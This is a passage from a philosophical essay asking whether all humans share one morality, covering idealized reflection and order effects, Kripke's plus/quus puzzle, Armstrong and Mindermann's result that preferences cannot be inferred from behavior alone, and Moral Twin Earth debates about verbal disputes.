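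Chappell also worried that nobody could be stubbornly wrong on Yudkowsky's account. If Bob's morality is whatever he would still believe after hearing the arguments, then once no argument can change his mind, even his contradictions seem to be part of his morality. In *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006), Chappell had rejected the view that an act is wrong for you if you disapprove of it, because it makes everyone infallible and leaves no room for moral progress. Idealization was partly meant to fix these problems, but on Yudkowsky's account it would do so only for people who would still change their minds.

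Yudkowsky could answer that "right" refers to a starting point and a specification of how it may change, so a fault Bob develops later doesn't alter what he was asking about. If Bob closed his mind last year, we can ask where the arguments would have led him before that. But this doesn't help if he was always stubborn. We would also have to decide how far back to go, because Bob at 15 might have reached a different end point from Bob at 40.

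### Moral arguments and proofs

In *Morality Isn't Logical*, the computer engineer Wei Dai contrasts moral reasoning with mathematics. Once we have checked a proof in a consistent system, we don't have to worry that someone will prove the opposite, but moral arguments give us no such assurance. For all we know, Dai writes, a person thinking about fairness "may just be taking a random walk" from one conclusion to another, and might have accepted quite different conclusions if she had heard the arguments in a different order or been in a different mood.

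Dai's example is a pair of blog posts, one by Yudkowsky and one by Dai, about people's tendency to care little more about a million strangers than about one. Suppose you would pay $10 to spare one stranger some misfortune and $1,000 to spare a million. Yudkowsky advises multiplying the $10 by a million, which implies that you should be willing to pay $10 million to spare them all. Dai pointed out that you could equally well divide the $1,000 by a million and conclude that sparing one stranger is worth a tenth of a cent. Either change would make you consistent, so consistency alone gives you no reason to choose one over the other.

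One commenter replied that sloppy reasoning about a subject doesn't show that careful reasoning about it is impossible. The followers of Pythagoras had no rigorous definition of a number and argued over whether irrational numbers exist, but later mathematicians made the subject precise. Dai agreed that the same could happen with morality, and claimed only that we don't yet know how to reason carefully about it and may never. Dai was more hopeful about decision theory, the study of rational choice, because the correct theory is probably simple and so easier to recognize, while human values may be too complicated for that.

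Yudkowsky replied that people's reasons for action have an "effective description", roughly one that a machine could follow, and that any idealized version of them would too. He didn't claim to have found this description. Dai objected that if this means only that some algorithm describes our moral thinking, the same is true of all our thinking. An algorithm can be path-dependent, as Gia's case shows, so Yudkowsky's claim doesn't guarantee a single result.

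Another commenter attributed the influence of order to framing effects and other biases, which affect mathematics less because proofs leave little room for them. The commenter thought "morality" names a definite mathematical object that we can't yet write down but could in theory identify by asking what a person would say after hearing every possible moral argument. Dai thought this couldn't be the definition, because if "right" meant whatever you would end up saying, you could say anything and be correct, like the second of Yudkowsky's two calculators. The commenter agreed, and treated the person's final answer as a way to find the object, not as what makes the answer true. But the commenter conceded that an argument might permanently change someone's intuitions, so that she was no longer talking about the same thing. Dai thought this was quite likely, and that nobody had done the work to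 rule it out.

That concession matters more for the unity claim than the random walk does. If an argument changes what Gia means by "right", her later verdicts are the output of a new computation and can't show what the old one would have produced.

### Knowing every life from the inside

A person may also have to learn the facts in some order. On a full-information account, your good depends on what you would choose for yourself if you completely understood your circumstances and the lives open to you. As Norlin (1995) explains in a review of an article by the philosopher Connie Rosati, you would have to imagine these as well as understand them intellectually. These accounts concern a person's own good, but theories of morality often require the same vivid knowledge. Firth's ideal observer, for example, has to imagine everyone's feelings at the same time.

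Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that nobody could hold all this knowledge from a single point of view. For example, someone who has already had many kisses can't learn from another one what a first kiss is like. We could imagine erasing her memory after each kiss, so that every kiss was her first, and then restoring all the memories together. But Sobel doubted that she would be in a fit state to compare them. He also thought that someone with so much experience might see her actual, less informed self as we would see ourselves after severe brain damage, and conclude that this self would be better off dead.

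David Velleman objected in 1988 that people can represent the same fact in different words or images, which may affect their desires differently, and that the word "vividly" doesn't pick out one of these representations. Rosati argued in 1995 that you can't fully appreciate a life without having the traits of the person who would lead it, and that those traits affect how you see every other life.

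The same problem arises for Ana and Ben. To know what loyalty is like for someone who has never doubted a friend, Ana would have to stop doubting hers. Then she would lose the viewpoint of a person whose friend betrayed her, which she also needs.

One reply to Sobel is that he demands too much precision. A good account of well-being may leave some pairs of lives unranked, just as a good definition of "bald" leaves some heads unclassified. This is a fair defense of full-information accounts, but anyone comparing two people's idealized judgments still needs to know how much these accounts leave undecided.

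Rosati also questioned why a fully informed self should have any authority over us, since our ideals about what kind of person to be may conflict with our present motives. Beaulieu answers in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that those ideals are part of a person's motives, so the fully informed self would inherit them. This makes the fully informed self less alien to the person, but it leaves open which should prevail when an ideal and a desire conflict.

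### Choosing the procedure

Different kinds of reflection may give different results, and Carlsmith argues in a 2021 essay on the limits of idealized values that we can't identify the best kind without making value judgments. A paperclip maximizer might have its goal written in one place in its code, so we could give it more knowledge and check that the goal stayed the same. Humans have a tangle of desires, intuitions and habits. If idealization turns this tangle into a definite set of values, we can't judge an idealization procedure by checking whether it preserves those values.

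Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. Should her idealized self read it? The change looks like brainwashing to her now, but after reading the novel she would call it insight. If idealization requires full information, it seems her idealized self would have to read the novel.

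In another example, Carlsmith imagines an idealized version of himself, which has a brain the size of a galaxy and wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing off tiny machines. It says the patterns are a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious, and that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith doesn't know whether to trust it.

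Full information does have a special claim to authority, because someone who has it has nothing left to learn about the world. But Carlsmith argues that if you can't learn from any fact what to want for its own sake, knowing all the facts won't resolve a conflict between two things you want. We have to add further requirements, such as empathy, calm, or a particular balance between simple principles and intuitions about cases. Each needs a defense, and we can't justify trusting a person's calm judgments over her passionate ones by appealing to the facts. Similarly, someone who says that Gia should hear about victims first, because people usually overlook them, is already favoring one side.

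### Why correct an attitude at all?

The philosopher David Enoch asked a more basic question in *Why Idealize?* (2005). Some theories say that things are good for you *because* you have certain attitudes toward them, but then refer to the attitudes you would have if you were better informed. Enoch asks why they don't use your actual attitudes. He compares idealizing to changing a watch's battery, which makes sense because there is a correct time for the watch to show. If the watch's reading determined the time, the watch could never be wrong, and we wouldn't have that reason to repair it.

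Enoch considers it ad hoc to defend idealization on the grounds that it gives more plausible answers. People often want things that turn out badly for them, but patching the theory to handle those cases doesn't explain why corrected attitudes should have authority. He is also not persuaded by the fact that people seek information before deciding what is good, because he thinks they do so on the assumption that there is an independent truth to find. He accepts that this practice could support a theory that openly revises our ordinary idea of value.

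Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that a desire based on a false picture of something isn't really a desire for that thing as it is. He compares idealization to a careful test of which ice cream flavor someone likes best. The testers might have her clean her palate between flavors, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order. They only want her to have an accurate impression of each flavor, so they don't need to know beforehand which one she ought to prefer.

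Enoch defended his challenge in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Dale Dorsey thinks critics and defenders have both overlooked the different roles idealization can play. He thinks theories that base value on attitudes do have to idealize those attitudes, but not in the way most supporters of these theories believe.

Sobel's reply gives us a good reason to correct Ana's beliefs about the harm, because otherwise she is judging a theft that didn't happen. But it doesn't help us choose between Gia's end points, since she has an accurate picture of the theft in both. A tester varies the order of the flavors because something like a lingering taste of toothpaste would distort the first one. To treat Gia's case the same way, we would have to show that the first argument she heard distorted her view of the second, rather than simply persuading her.

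### Three repairs

We could keep only the verdicts that Gia would reach by every path. We could also compare how likely people are to reach each end point, or choose each person's procedure by that person's own standards. The table applies these three repairs to thefts by a friend to whom each person owes a loyalty of 3. It assumes that both orders are equally likely, that Ana and Ben keep their weights whatever they hear, that Gia thinks victims deserve to be heard first, and that Hal thinks the accused does.

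| Pair | Verdicts reached by every path | Chances of each end point | Own choice of procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gia and Hal | same, but neither has a verdict between 1.5 and 6 | same | different |
| Gia and Ana | no conflict, but only Ana has a verdict between 1.5 and 6 | different | same |
| Ana and Ben | conflict between 1.5 and 6 | different | different |

The first repair is the most cautious, and it may be enough for some purposes. Carlsmith thinks that hardly any of his possible idealized selves would devote themselves to eating bricks or torturing cats, so he can call those things mistakes without choosing among the selves. If the same is true of nearly everyone, people agree on at least those mistakes. But the more paths of reflection we allow, the less their results are likely to have in common, and we still have to exclude brainwashing without assuming which conclusions are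 right. The absence of conflict also isn't transitive. Gia conflicts with neither Ana nor Ben, but Ana and Ben conflict with each other, so we can't group all three as sharing a morality.

Comparing the chances of each end point avoids that problem, but it allows two people to share a morality without agreeing. Gia and Hal have the same chances, yet if each hears the arguments in a random order, they will end up agreeing only half the time. If nine orders in ten began with the victims, they would agree 82% of the time, so the rate also depends on how we choose the orders. A population could share one morality in this sense and still remain divided forever, with nobody making a mistake.

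It could even be true because reflection erased people's starting points. Suppose moral thinking is a random walk between two views. Each new argument has a 10% chance of moving a person from the first view to the second, and a 20% chance of moving her back. In the long run, she will hold the first view two thirds of the time, wherever she started. Everyone with the same chances of changing their minds would count as sharing a morality, including people who began with opposite values.

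The third repair can give each person a single result, and it fits Yudkowsky's willingness to let Bob decide which influences on him are legitimate. But Gia and Hal now count as having different moralities only because they disagree about who should speak first. Carlsmith doubts that most people have a settled preference among procedures. Even if they do, he asks why that preference should overrule their other values, and how it could be mistaken if it sets the standard for everything else.

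Asking instead which procedure Gia would choose after reflection requires a procedure for that reflection. Her approval afterwards isn't enough to justify a procedure, because successful brainwashing would win it too. A reader of Carlsmith's essay suggested taking small steps, each approved by the person about to take it. This seems safer than one large leap, though the reader admitted that even early steps could change the balance between a person's conflicting desires.

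Carlsmith concludes that people sometimes have to choose what to value, and that the choice partly creates their values instead of revealing them. If he is right, there may be no answer yet to whether Gia shares Ana's morality, because the answer depends partly on a choice Gia hasn't made.

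## What makes a judgment an error rather than a sign of different values?

Idealization removes a person's errors, so it requires knowing which of her judgments are errors. This is often easy. If Ana overestimates the harm of a theft, she will usually admit it once she sees the evidence. But Richard Chappell asked what makes it true that Bob is misapplying a morality he shares with Sally rather than correctly applying a different one. Philosophers have argued about a similar question in arithmetic since the 1980s, and two AI researchers later proved a theorem that makes the question about values precise.

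### Plus and quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke presented a puzzle he found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's work. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A skeptic objects that by "plus" you have always meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise, so you should have answered 5. All your past sums fit both rules.

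In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the skeptic asks what makes it true that you meant plus, and she lets you remember everything perfectly and cite any fact about your mind or behavior. If you answer that you learned to add by putting two heaps of marbles together and counting them, then according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein*, she can reply that by "count" you meant "quount", which fits your past counting but gives 5 when the marbles come from large heaps. She can reinterpret any further rule in the same way.

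A more promising answer is that you meant plus because you were disposed to give the sum. But some numbers are too long for anyone to read in a lifetime, so a rule that differs from addition only for those numbers also fits all your dispositions. People are also disposed to make mistakes. Smith always forgets to carry, so he says that 19 + 19 is 28. We want to say that he adds badly, but if he means whatever he is disposed to answer, he is correctly computing some other function.

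### Ideal conditions

We could look instead at what Smith would answer under ideal conditions. Kripke thought this would either leave the question open or assume its answer. If ideal conditions mean giving Smith a much larger brain and a much longer life, nobody knows what he would say, and he might go insane. If they mean that Smith succeeds in doing what he intends, we first have to know whether he intends to add.

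Boghossian later argued that even if a being with a brain the size of the universe would give the sum, that wouldn't be a fact about Smith. Such a being would also beat the world chess champion, which Smith doesn't have the potential to do. One could say the same about Carlsmith's idealized self with a brain the size of a galaxy.

In 2020 Jared Warren proposed more modest conditions, requiring only that the person be clearheaded, meaning not drunk, exhausted or breathing strange chemicals. On his account, someone means addition if she gives the sum in nearly all such situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a clearheaded person might mean a quus-like function and compute it wrongly every time, and that we can rule this out only by adding the condition that she means addition. Smith is a more ordinary problem for Warren, because Smith forgets to carry even when sober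 and well rested.

Boghossian's *The Rule-Following Considerations* (1989) gives a general reason to doubt that anyone can describe error-free conditions without assuming the answer. A person who sees a currawong, an Australian bird, may take it for a magpie because she thinks magpies look like that, because she thinks only magpies live nearby, or because someone she trusts told her so. Endlessly many sets of beliefs could mislead her. Error-free conditions would have to exclude them all, and we could not describe such conditions without already knowing what her beliefs are about.

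### Ana's mother

Suppose Ana has only judged people to whom she owes a loyalty of 6 or less. Her verdicts fit the formula 2 × harm − loyalty. They also fit a rule that uses this formula up to a loyalty of 6 and requires silence above that. Then her mother steals something. The harm is 6 and the loyalty is 8, so the formula gives 4, which means Ana should report the theft, but she keeps quiet. Either she lost her nerve and misapplied the formula, or she correctly applied the rule that requires silence when loyalty is above 6.

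In arithmetic, hardly anyone seriously thinks you mean quus. David Lewis argued in 1983 that adding is more natural than quadding, and so a better candidate for what you intend. His argument helps much less in ethics, because many people defend exemptions for parents. When someone told Confucius about an upright man who had testified against his father for stealing a sheep, Confucius replied that where he came from, fathers and sons cover up for each other. The skeptic about Ana can therefore cite a real moral tradition in support of her reading.

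Some philosophers conclude that what a person means by "plus" is a basic fact about them, which we can't explain in other terms. Kripke called this move desperate, but Boghossian points out that Kripke never showed such facts to be impossible. If there were basic facts of this kind about morality, Chappell's question would have an answer. But if two people had studied everything else about Bob and still disagreed, they would have no way to find that answer.

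### Any values fit any behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an AI could work out what people want by watching what they do. They use three terms:

- A policy, π, gives the action a person takes in every possible situation.
- A reward function, *R*, here represents how much the person values each action in each situation.
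- A planner, *p*, turns a reward function into a policy. It contains all the person's rationality, biases and limitations.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows a person's whole policy, π, so the difficulty doesn't come from having seen too little. A planner *p* and a reward function *R* fit the person if *p*(*R*) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner fits, because a planner can produce π whatever reward function it receives.

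Suppose Ida sometimes finds a lost wallet, which she can return or keep, and she always returns it. At least three descriptions fit.

| Description of Ida | Reward for returning | Reward for keeping | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good values, rational | 1 | 0 | takes the action with the higher reward |
| Opposite values, perfectly anti-rational | −1 | 0 | takes the action with the lower reward |
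| No values, mere habit | 0 | 0 | returns wallets whatever the rewards are |

All three descriptions predict that Ida will return every wallet she finds. Asking her why wouldn't show which is right, because her answer is one more action. If she says she cares about the owners, the anti-rational description can treat this as another failure to do what she wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that descriptions of these three kinds exist for any policy, and call them degenerate. The rational description gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, with a planner that chooses the action with the highest immediate reward. The anti-rational description makes those rewards negative and has the planner choose the lowest. The habit description gives every action a reward of 0 and builds the policy into the planner. The rational description looks sensible for Ida, but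 it is absurd for a person with ordinary failings, because it implies that she wanted every blunder she made. The anti-rational description makes everything she does a mistake by her own standards, while the habit description gives her no standards, so she can't make a mistake.

An assistant that helps Ida return wallets serves her well if the first description is right and badly if the second is. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem showing that, whatever an assistant does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

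### Simplicity doesn't help

When rival theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running a planner on a reward function produces the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each of the three degenerate pairs adds only a few lines of code to the policy, so all three are nearly as simple as a fitting pair can be.

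A reasonable account of someone's values has an exact opposite that is about as simple. The opposite account puts a minus sign in front of the reward function and has the planner flip the sign back before it plans. The two changes cancel out, so the behavior stays the same, and the program is only a few symbols longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann also think that a reasonable account would be much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it would have to specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and it would be false if the shortest program for a person's behavior stored her values and searched for good ways to achieve them. The reasonable account would then be about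 as simple as the degenerate ones, but simplicity would still not favor the reasonable account over the degenerate ones or over its own opposite.

According to an editor's note to a version of Armstrong's argument, the proof uses one measure of simplicity and doesn't clearly extend to others, although the editor suspects that other measures would fail too. Armstrong and Mindermann did consider measures that also count a program's running time, and found that these don't remove the problem.

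### Two people and a pill

Suppose Jon also returns every wallet. He and Ida may share values, or they may have opposite values if one of them is rational and the other anti-rational. If Jon instead keeps every wallet, they may still share values, because Jon may always do the opposite of what he wants. So without an assumption about planners, Jon and Ida's behavior is no evidence of whether they share values.

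Assuming that Ida and Jon have the same planner helps somewhat. A planner produces only one policy from each reward function, so if they act differently, their reward functions must differ. Their reward functions may also differ when they act alike, because a planner can produce the same policy from many reward functions. Their behavior also can't show that they have the same planner.

So disagreements alone can't refute the unity claim, since its defenders can blame all of them on people's planners.

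Yudkowsky's pill, which makes a person want to kill, raises the same difficulty. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss similar cases, in which drugs or brain surgery change what people do. We can say that the person's values haven't changed and the drug has overridden her planner. Or we can say that she has always had a more complicated reward function, which favors killing after the pill, and that she pursues it rationally throughout. Yudkowsky's view that killing would still be wrong fits the first description, but her behavior fits both.

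### Assuming something about the planner

Researchers who infer values from choices have to assume something about how people choose. Many assume that people take better options more often, according to a known formula. As *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains, if we also know how a person discounts the future and what her actions lead to, her choices determine her rewards except for potential shaping, a change to the reward function that doesn't affect which actions are best.

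Other researchers assume they know an agent's values and infer its beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a tennis player. We can reasonably assume she wants to win the game, and then estimate what she believes about her chances with different serves. We can't make a similar assumption about Bob, because we are trying to find out what he values.

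If we assume less about how rational a person is, we can infer less about her values from her choices. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies someone who is still learning to get what she wants. If we assume only that her average loss from mistakes shrinks toward zero, we can find out which action she prefers in each situation, but in general nothing about how she ranks the others. We can learn much more by assuming the usual formula for how her choices depend on the values of her actions, but to follow it perfectly she would have to know exactly how valuable each action was, which real people don't know.

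*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) considers people for whom attention takes effort. Even if they weigh this effort rationally, their choices are compatible with many combinations of values and levels of effort. Suppose half of all thefts are serious, and Ben never reports a friend without first checking whether the theft was serious. Reporting a serious theft has value *v* to him, and checking takes effort *c*, measured on the same scale, so he will check only if *v*/2 is greater than *c*. If he never checks, *v* could be 4 and *c* 3, or *v* could be 10 and *c* 6. In the second case he cares much more about serious thefts, but also finds it much harder to look into a friend's affairs.

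*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) mentions observing people in additional environments as a way to learn more about their rewards. That can help if we know the planner, but it can't overcome Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because the policy in the theorem already covers every situation.

### Looking inside the head

The theorem is only about behavior, so a person's brain might reveal what her behavior doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but he is playing so confidently that he may have the one hand that beats hers. She stays in. Perhaps she wants his money and expects to win because of her cards. Or perhaps she wants to flatter him by losing and expects to lose because of his confidence. If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code to see whether it examines the cards or the opponent,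 and whether it stays in when the chance of winning is high or low.

This works only if the variable labeled "chance of winning" represents the chance of winning, and brain states have no labels. We can still learn a lot about a state from its causes and effects. If Ida's brain compares the two options before she acts, and changing the result of the comparison changes what she does, she isn't acting merely from habit. This could show that she and Jon decide in different ways.

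Brain evidence is less useful for ruling out the reversed description. If we change the sign of every number, a mechanism that picks the highest becomes one that picks the lowest, and the two may be the same mechanism in different notations. We can ignore the difference when asking whether Ida and Jon run the same process, but it matters when asking whether Ida has made a mistake, because she has done what she values in one notation and the opposite in the other.

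### What evolution selected for

We could also call a judgment an error if the mechanism behind it isn't doing what natural selection favored it for. On that view, some apparent biases might be good strategies for the environments our ancestors lived in. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this assumes we want roughly what natural selection favors, which we certainly don't. For example, a man who uses contraception may have fewer children, but he isn't mistaken about what he wants.

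The history of selection may not identify a single standard. If most of our ancestors' neighbors were relatives, selection would have favored helping neighbors and helping relatives about equally, so that history may not settle whether kindness to an unrelated neighbor is a malfunction. Boghossian's argument also applies here, because a mechanism can work as it should and still produce a false judgment from a false belief. For an AI system, the corresponding standard would be what its developers trained it to do. In both cases the history is a matter of fact, but we would still have to decide to treat it as the standard for error.

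### What people take back

Perhaps the best evidence is what people themselves would call a mistake. If Ana later says she should have reported her mother, she probably lost her nerve. If she says of course she kept quiet, the exemption for parents is probably part of her morality. Armstrong's *Normative assumptions* treats regret as one of the main reasons people see themselves as having particular values. When they regret the decision itself, not just its outcome, they also see themselves as partly irrational.

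The philosopher Hannah Ginsborg answers Kripke in a similar way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks that meaning something by a word involves being disposed to use it in certain ways and taking those uses to be appropriate. Critics reply that the uses someone finds appropriate may still fit more than one rule.

People's assessments of their own errors are also unstable. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which choices were rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles. People disagreed, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one of the answers. A person can also regret the wrong thing. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery and believes he is doing wrong, so if his own assessment settles the matter, his kindness to Jim counts as an error.

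What Ana would take back, and under which conditions, is a fact about her that we can compare with the same fact about Ben. But expressing regret is behavior too, so the theorem applies to it. An anti-rational person might regret exactly the acts that served her values. To use regret as evidence, we have to assume that what people regret is usually a real mistake.

### Shared assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as rational and can't come from observation alone. They point out that people constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and that these judgments often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers as well as machines, they conclude that people must share some normative assumptions.

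Agreement about which judgments are errors is a kind of unity, but a narrower one than the unity claim. Ana and Ben could agree that a verdict Ana gave while drunk was a mistake and still weigh harm and loyalty differently. This agreement also has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behavior.

Kripke's own solution to his puzzle relies on other people too. He accepted that no fact about Jones makes it true that Jones means plus. We may still say that Jones means plus if his answers agree with ours often enough, and this practice is useful when, for example, we buy five apples from him. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) applies the puzzle to language models and finds that, while an ongoing practice holds a speaker to a rule, a model under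 test is checked only against a fixed record of past judgments.

Boghossian objects to a stronger theory, on which agreement with the community makes an answer correct. On a dark night, everyone might mistake a cow for a horse. If the community can't be wrong, "horse" must mean "horse or cow that looks like a horse in the dark". The theory is worse when applied to morality, because it implies that a society in which everyone accepted slavery could not be mistaken about it.

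If Bob and Sally share a standard for telling errors from differences in values, whether Bob has made an error by that standard is a matter of fact. But their agreement doesn't show that the standard is right, and another community could draw the line elsewhere. So Chappell's question has only a partial answer. Facts about how Bob reaches his verdict, and what he would take back, can often show whether he is miscalculating, but someone still has to interpret those facts. Sally may see Bob's upbringing as a source of error unless he can defend its influence with an argument, while Bob thinks a tradition needs no such defense.

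## Is "all humans share one morality" a claim about people or about a word?

If we count every judgment that sets a person apart from everyone else as an error, no evidence can count against the claim that all humans share one morality. Defining "morality" a certain way can have the same effect. On what I'll call the substantive reading, the claim describes how people make moral judgments, and it could turn out to be false. On the verbal reading, "morality" names one particular computation, so someone whose computation differs enough is talking about something other than morality and doesn't count against the claim.

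Suppose researchers could fully inform 100 people and then ask them whether it is wrong to hurt somebody for fun.

| People who say it is wrong | Substantive reading | Verbal reading |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | true | true |
| 97 | true if 97% is "nearly all" | true, and the other 3 have no morality |
| 50 | false | true, and the other 50 have no morality |

Yudkowsky's posts support both readings. The substantive reading fits his notation in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, where he writes "morality_Bob" and "morality_Sally" for the computations behind two people's judgments and so leaves open whether they are the same. It also fits a dialogue he wrote for Bob and Sally. Sally predicts that most humans would come to agree with her about abortion if they knew the same facts and heard the same arguments, and Bob accepts that their moralities might be impossible to reconcile.

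The verbal reading fits one of Yudkowsky's replies in the comments. A reader said that he thought his own belief system was the best he had found, but that he would think the same of any other system he held. Yudkowsky answered that the reader would instead find the other system "frooter", which isn't at all the same thing as "better". If "morality" works the way "better" does here, everyone who has a morality has ours, however many people disagree with us.

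Yudkowsky's advice to save the verdict "we are only different optimization processes" for paperclip maximizers is also ambiguous. He may believe that humans are in fact alike, or he may be ruling out ever saying this about a human. Toby Ord, commenting on *Morality as Fixed Computation*, suggested that each person P has a question, Q<sub>P</sub>, and that "I should do X" means that X answers it. He agreed with another reader, Allan Crossman, that Yudkowsky's position is commonly called relativism. Another commenter replied to Crossman that Yudkowsky thinks the question is the same for all humans, but this answers Crossman only if Yudkowsky means it as a claim about people.

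### Banning the word

Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word means. He borrows an example from William James, in which a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "going round" means, and people who understand this have nothing left to argue about. He does if it means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it.

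Chalmers's test is to ban the disputed word and see whether the parties can still state something they disagree about. Suppose Kay says that all humans share one morality and Leo denies it. Without the word "morality", Kay might predict that 97 of the 100 informed people would condemn hurting somebody for fun, while Leo predicts 60, so they disagree about people. But if they both predict 97, and Kay says that the other three have no morality while Leo says that they have a different one, they can't state their disagreement without the word.

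Chalmers suggests replacing a disputed word with numbered ones, and we can also do this for "the same computation". Let "same<sub>1</sub>" mean giving the same verdict in every case and "same<sub>2</sub>" mean combining the same considerations in the same way. Ana and Ben are the same<sub>2</sub> but not the same<sub>1</sub>. If somebody accepts this and knows everything else about how Ana and Ben judge, but still wonders whether they *really* run the same computation, the remaining question is about how to use the word "same".

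The test can fail when no other words can express the disagreement. If a Kantian and a consequentialist can't use "right", they will argue about what people ought to do, and if they can't use "ought" either, they may have no way to state their disagreement. Chalmers thinks they have then reached "bedrock", a concept so basic that no simpler terms can express what is at issue, and he doesn't conclude that the disagreement was verbal. We therefore can't use the test to determine whether Bob and Sally's argument about abortion is verbal. It works better on the unity claim, which is about how people judge and not about who is right, though Kay and Leo could still reach bedrock if they disagreed about what counts as sound reasoning.

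### Arguing with Martians

If "right" names the computation in the speaker's own head, people who run different computations can't contradict each other. Horgan and Timmons (1996) argue in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step* that this is a reason to reject the family of theories held by Richard Boyd, David Brink and Peter Railton, which treat moral words somewhat like scientific ones. On Boyd's view, "good" refers to whatever natural property regulates how humans use the word, much as "water" refers to H<sub>2</sub>O.

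Hilary Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. The inhabitants call it "water". Putnam thought their word means something different from ours, so a visitor from Earth who says "this isn't water" isn't contradicting them.

In 1996, Horgan and Timmons used Martians to make the same point as their earlier Moral Twin Earth example. Suppose that all humans would accept a consequentialist theory if they reflected ideally, and that all Martians would accept a theory based on duties. A human says that it is right to kill one person to save five, and a Martian says that it isn't. If "right" worked like "water", the two could mean different things by it and both be correct. Horgan and Timmons think that common sense rejects this, and that we would translate the Martian's word as "right" and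 start arguing. They call a theory chauvinistic if it ties a word's meaning so closely to one group's usage that it denies such disagreements.

Chappell similarly complained that Yudkowsky's theory leaves no room for disagreement. Yudkowsky answered that nobody can treat the existence of moral disagreement as an irrefutable premise before explaining what moral disagreement is. Chappell replied that even if the premise isn't irrefutable, having to deny it is a serious drawback for a theory.

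Horgan and Timmons don't believe that all humans would converge. They cite Putnam's account of his disagreement with a colleague, Robert Nozick, who thought it wrong for governments to spend money on welfare, or even on public schools. Both men had thought hard and knew the available facts, and Horgan and Timmons find it very unlikely that further reflection would have brought them to agree. A theory that ties the meaning of "wrong" to each man's moral standards would imply that they were talking past each other.

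One could instead tie the meaning only to platitudes that everybody accepts, such as "if an act is wrong, you ought not to do it". Horgan and Timmons reply that these platitudes don't determine which acts are wrong. A defender of the unity claim has the same problem. She excludes Putnam or Nozick if she defines "morality" by a complete moral theory, but she includes the Martians along with both men if she defines it by the platitudes alone.

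Merli (2002), in *Return to Moral Twin Earth*, argues that the example leaves out too much and becomes less convincing with more detail, and that taking its assumptions seriously gives us reason to revise our first reaction. He also suggests that the conflict could lie in the final "ought" before action, which expresses a decision and doesn't describe anything. A human and a Martian who share a spaceship could then mean different things by "right" and still disagree about whether to sacrifice a passenger.

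Dowell (2014), in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, doubts that our reactions to such stories are evidence. In Putnam's story, we use our own word, "water", to classify a liquid. In the moral version, we judge whether our word means the same as a word in an invented language we don't speak. Being able to use our own word doesn't enable us to make that comparison. Children learn "wrong" early, often from overhearing it, and nobody expects them to translate an unknown language. Dowell compares theories of meaning to theories in biology, where experts don't ask the public to decide whether two processes are of the same type.

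I find this convincing as a warning against using Martians to discover what "right" means, but it doesn't support the unity claim. If Putnam and Nozick would never have agreed about welfare spending, then they had different ways of judging it, no matter which theory of the word "wrong" is correct.

### Agreement by definition

Philosophers have proposed several other links between moral words and shared moral views. Each is somewhat plausible as an account of meaning or interpretation, but relying too heavily on any of them can make "all humans share one morality" true by definition.

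Frank Jackson's moral functionalism holds that moral words get their meanings from folk morality, the network of moral beliefs that ordinary people hold. According to *Moral Functionalism* (Jackson and Pettit, 2023), some of these beliefs are about which acts are right or wrong, such as that killing is usually wrong. Others connect moral words with each other, and others connect moral beliefs with behavior, such as that people who think they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians. To define the moral words, we write all these beliefs as one long sentence and replace each moral word with a blank. Rightness is the property that fills the "right" blank when all the blanks are filled with properties that together make the sentence true.

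Present folk morality contains mistakes and contradictions, so Jackson and Pettit use a mature version, "the theory we will end up converging on". A defender could use that "we" to guarantee unity by saying that if Ben ended up with a different theory, he wasn't one of us and had been using "right" to mean something else. Jackson and Pettit don't say this. They think shared meanings need an explanation, since intending to mean what other people mean doesn't ensure that you do. Their optimistic answer is a prediction that people will agree substantially after enough reflection, and it could turn out to be false. Elliott and Isserow, in *Moral Kombat*, also defend analyzing moral words in nonmoral terms, and argue that disagreement between communities creates no special problem for this approach.

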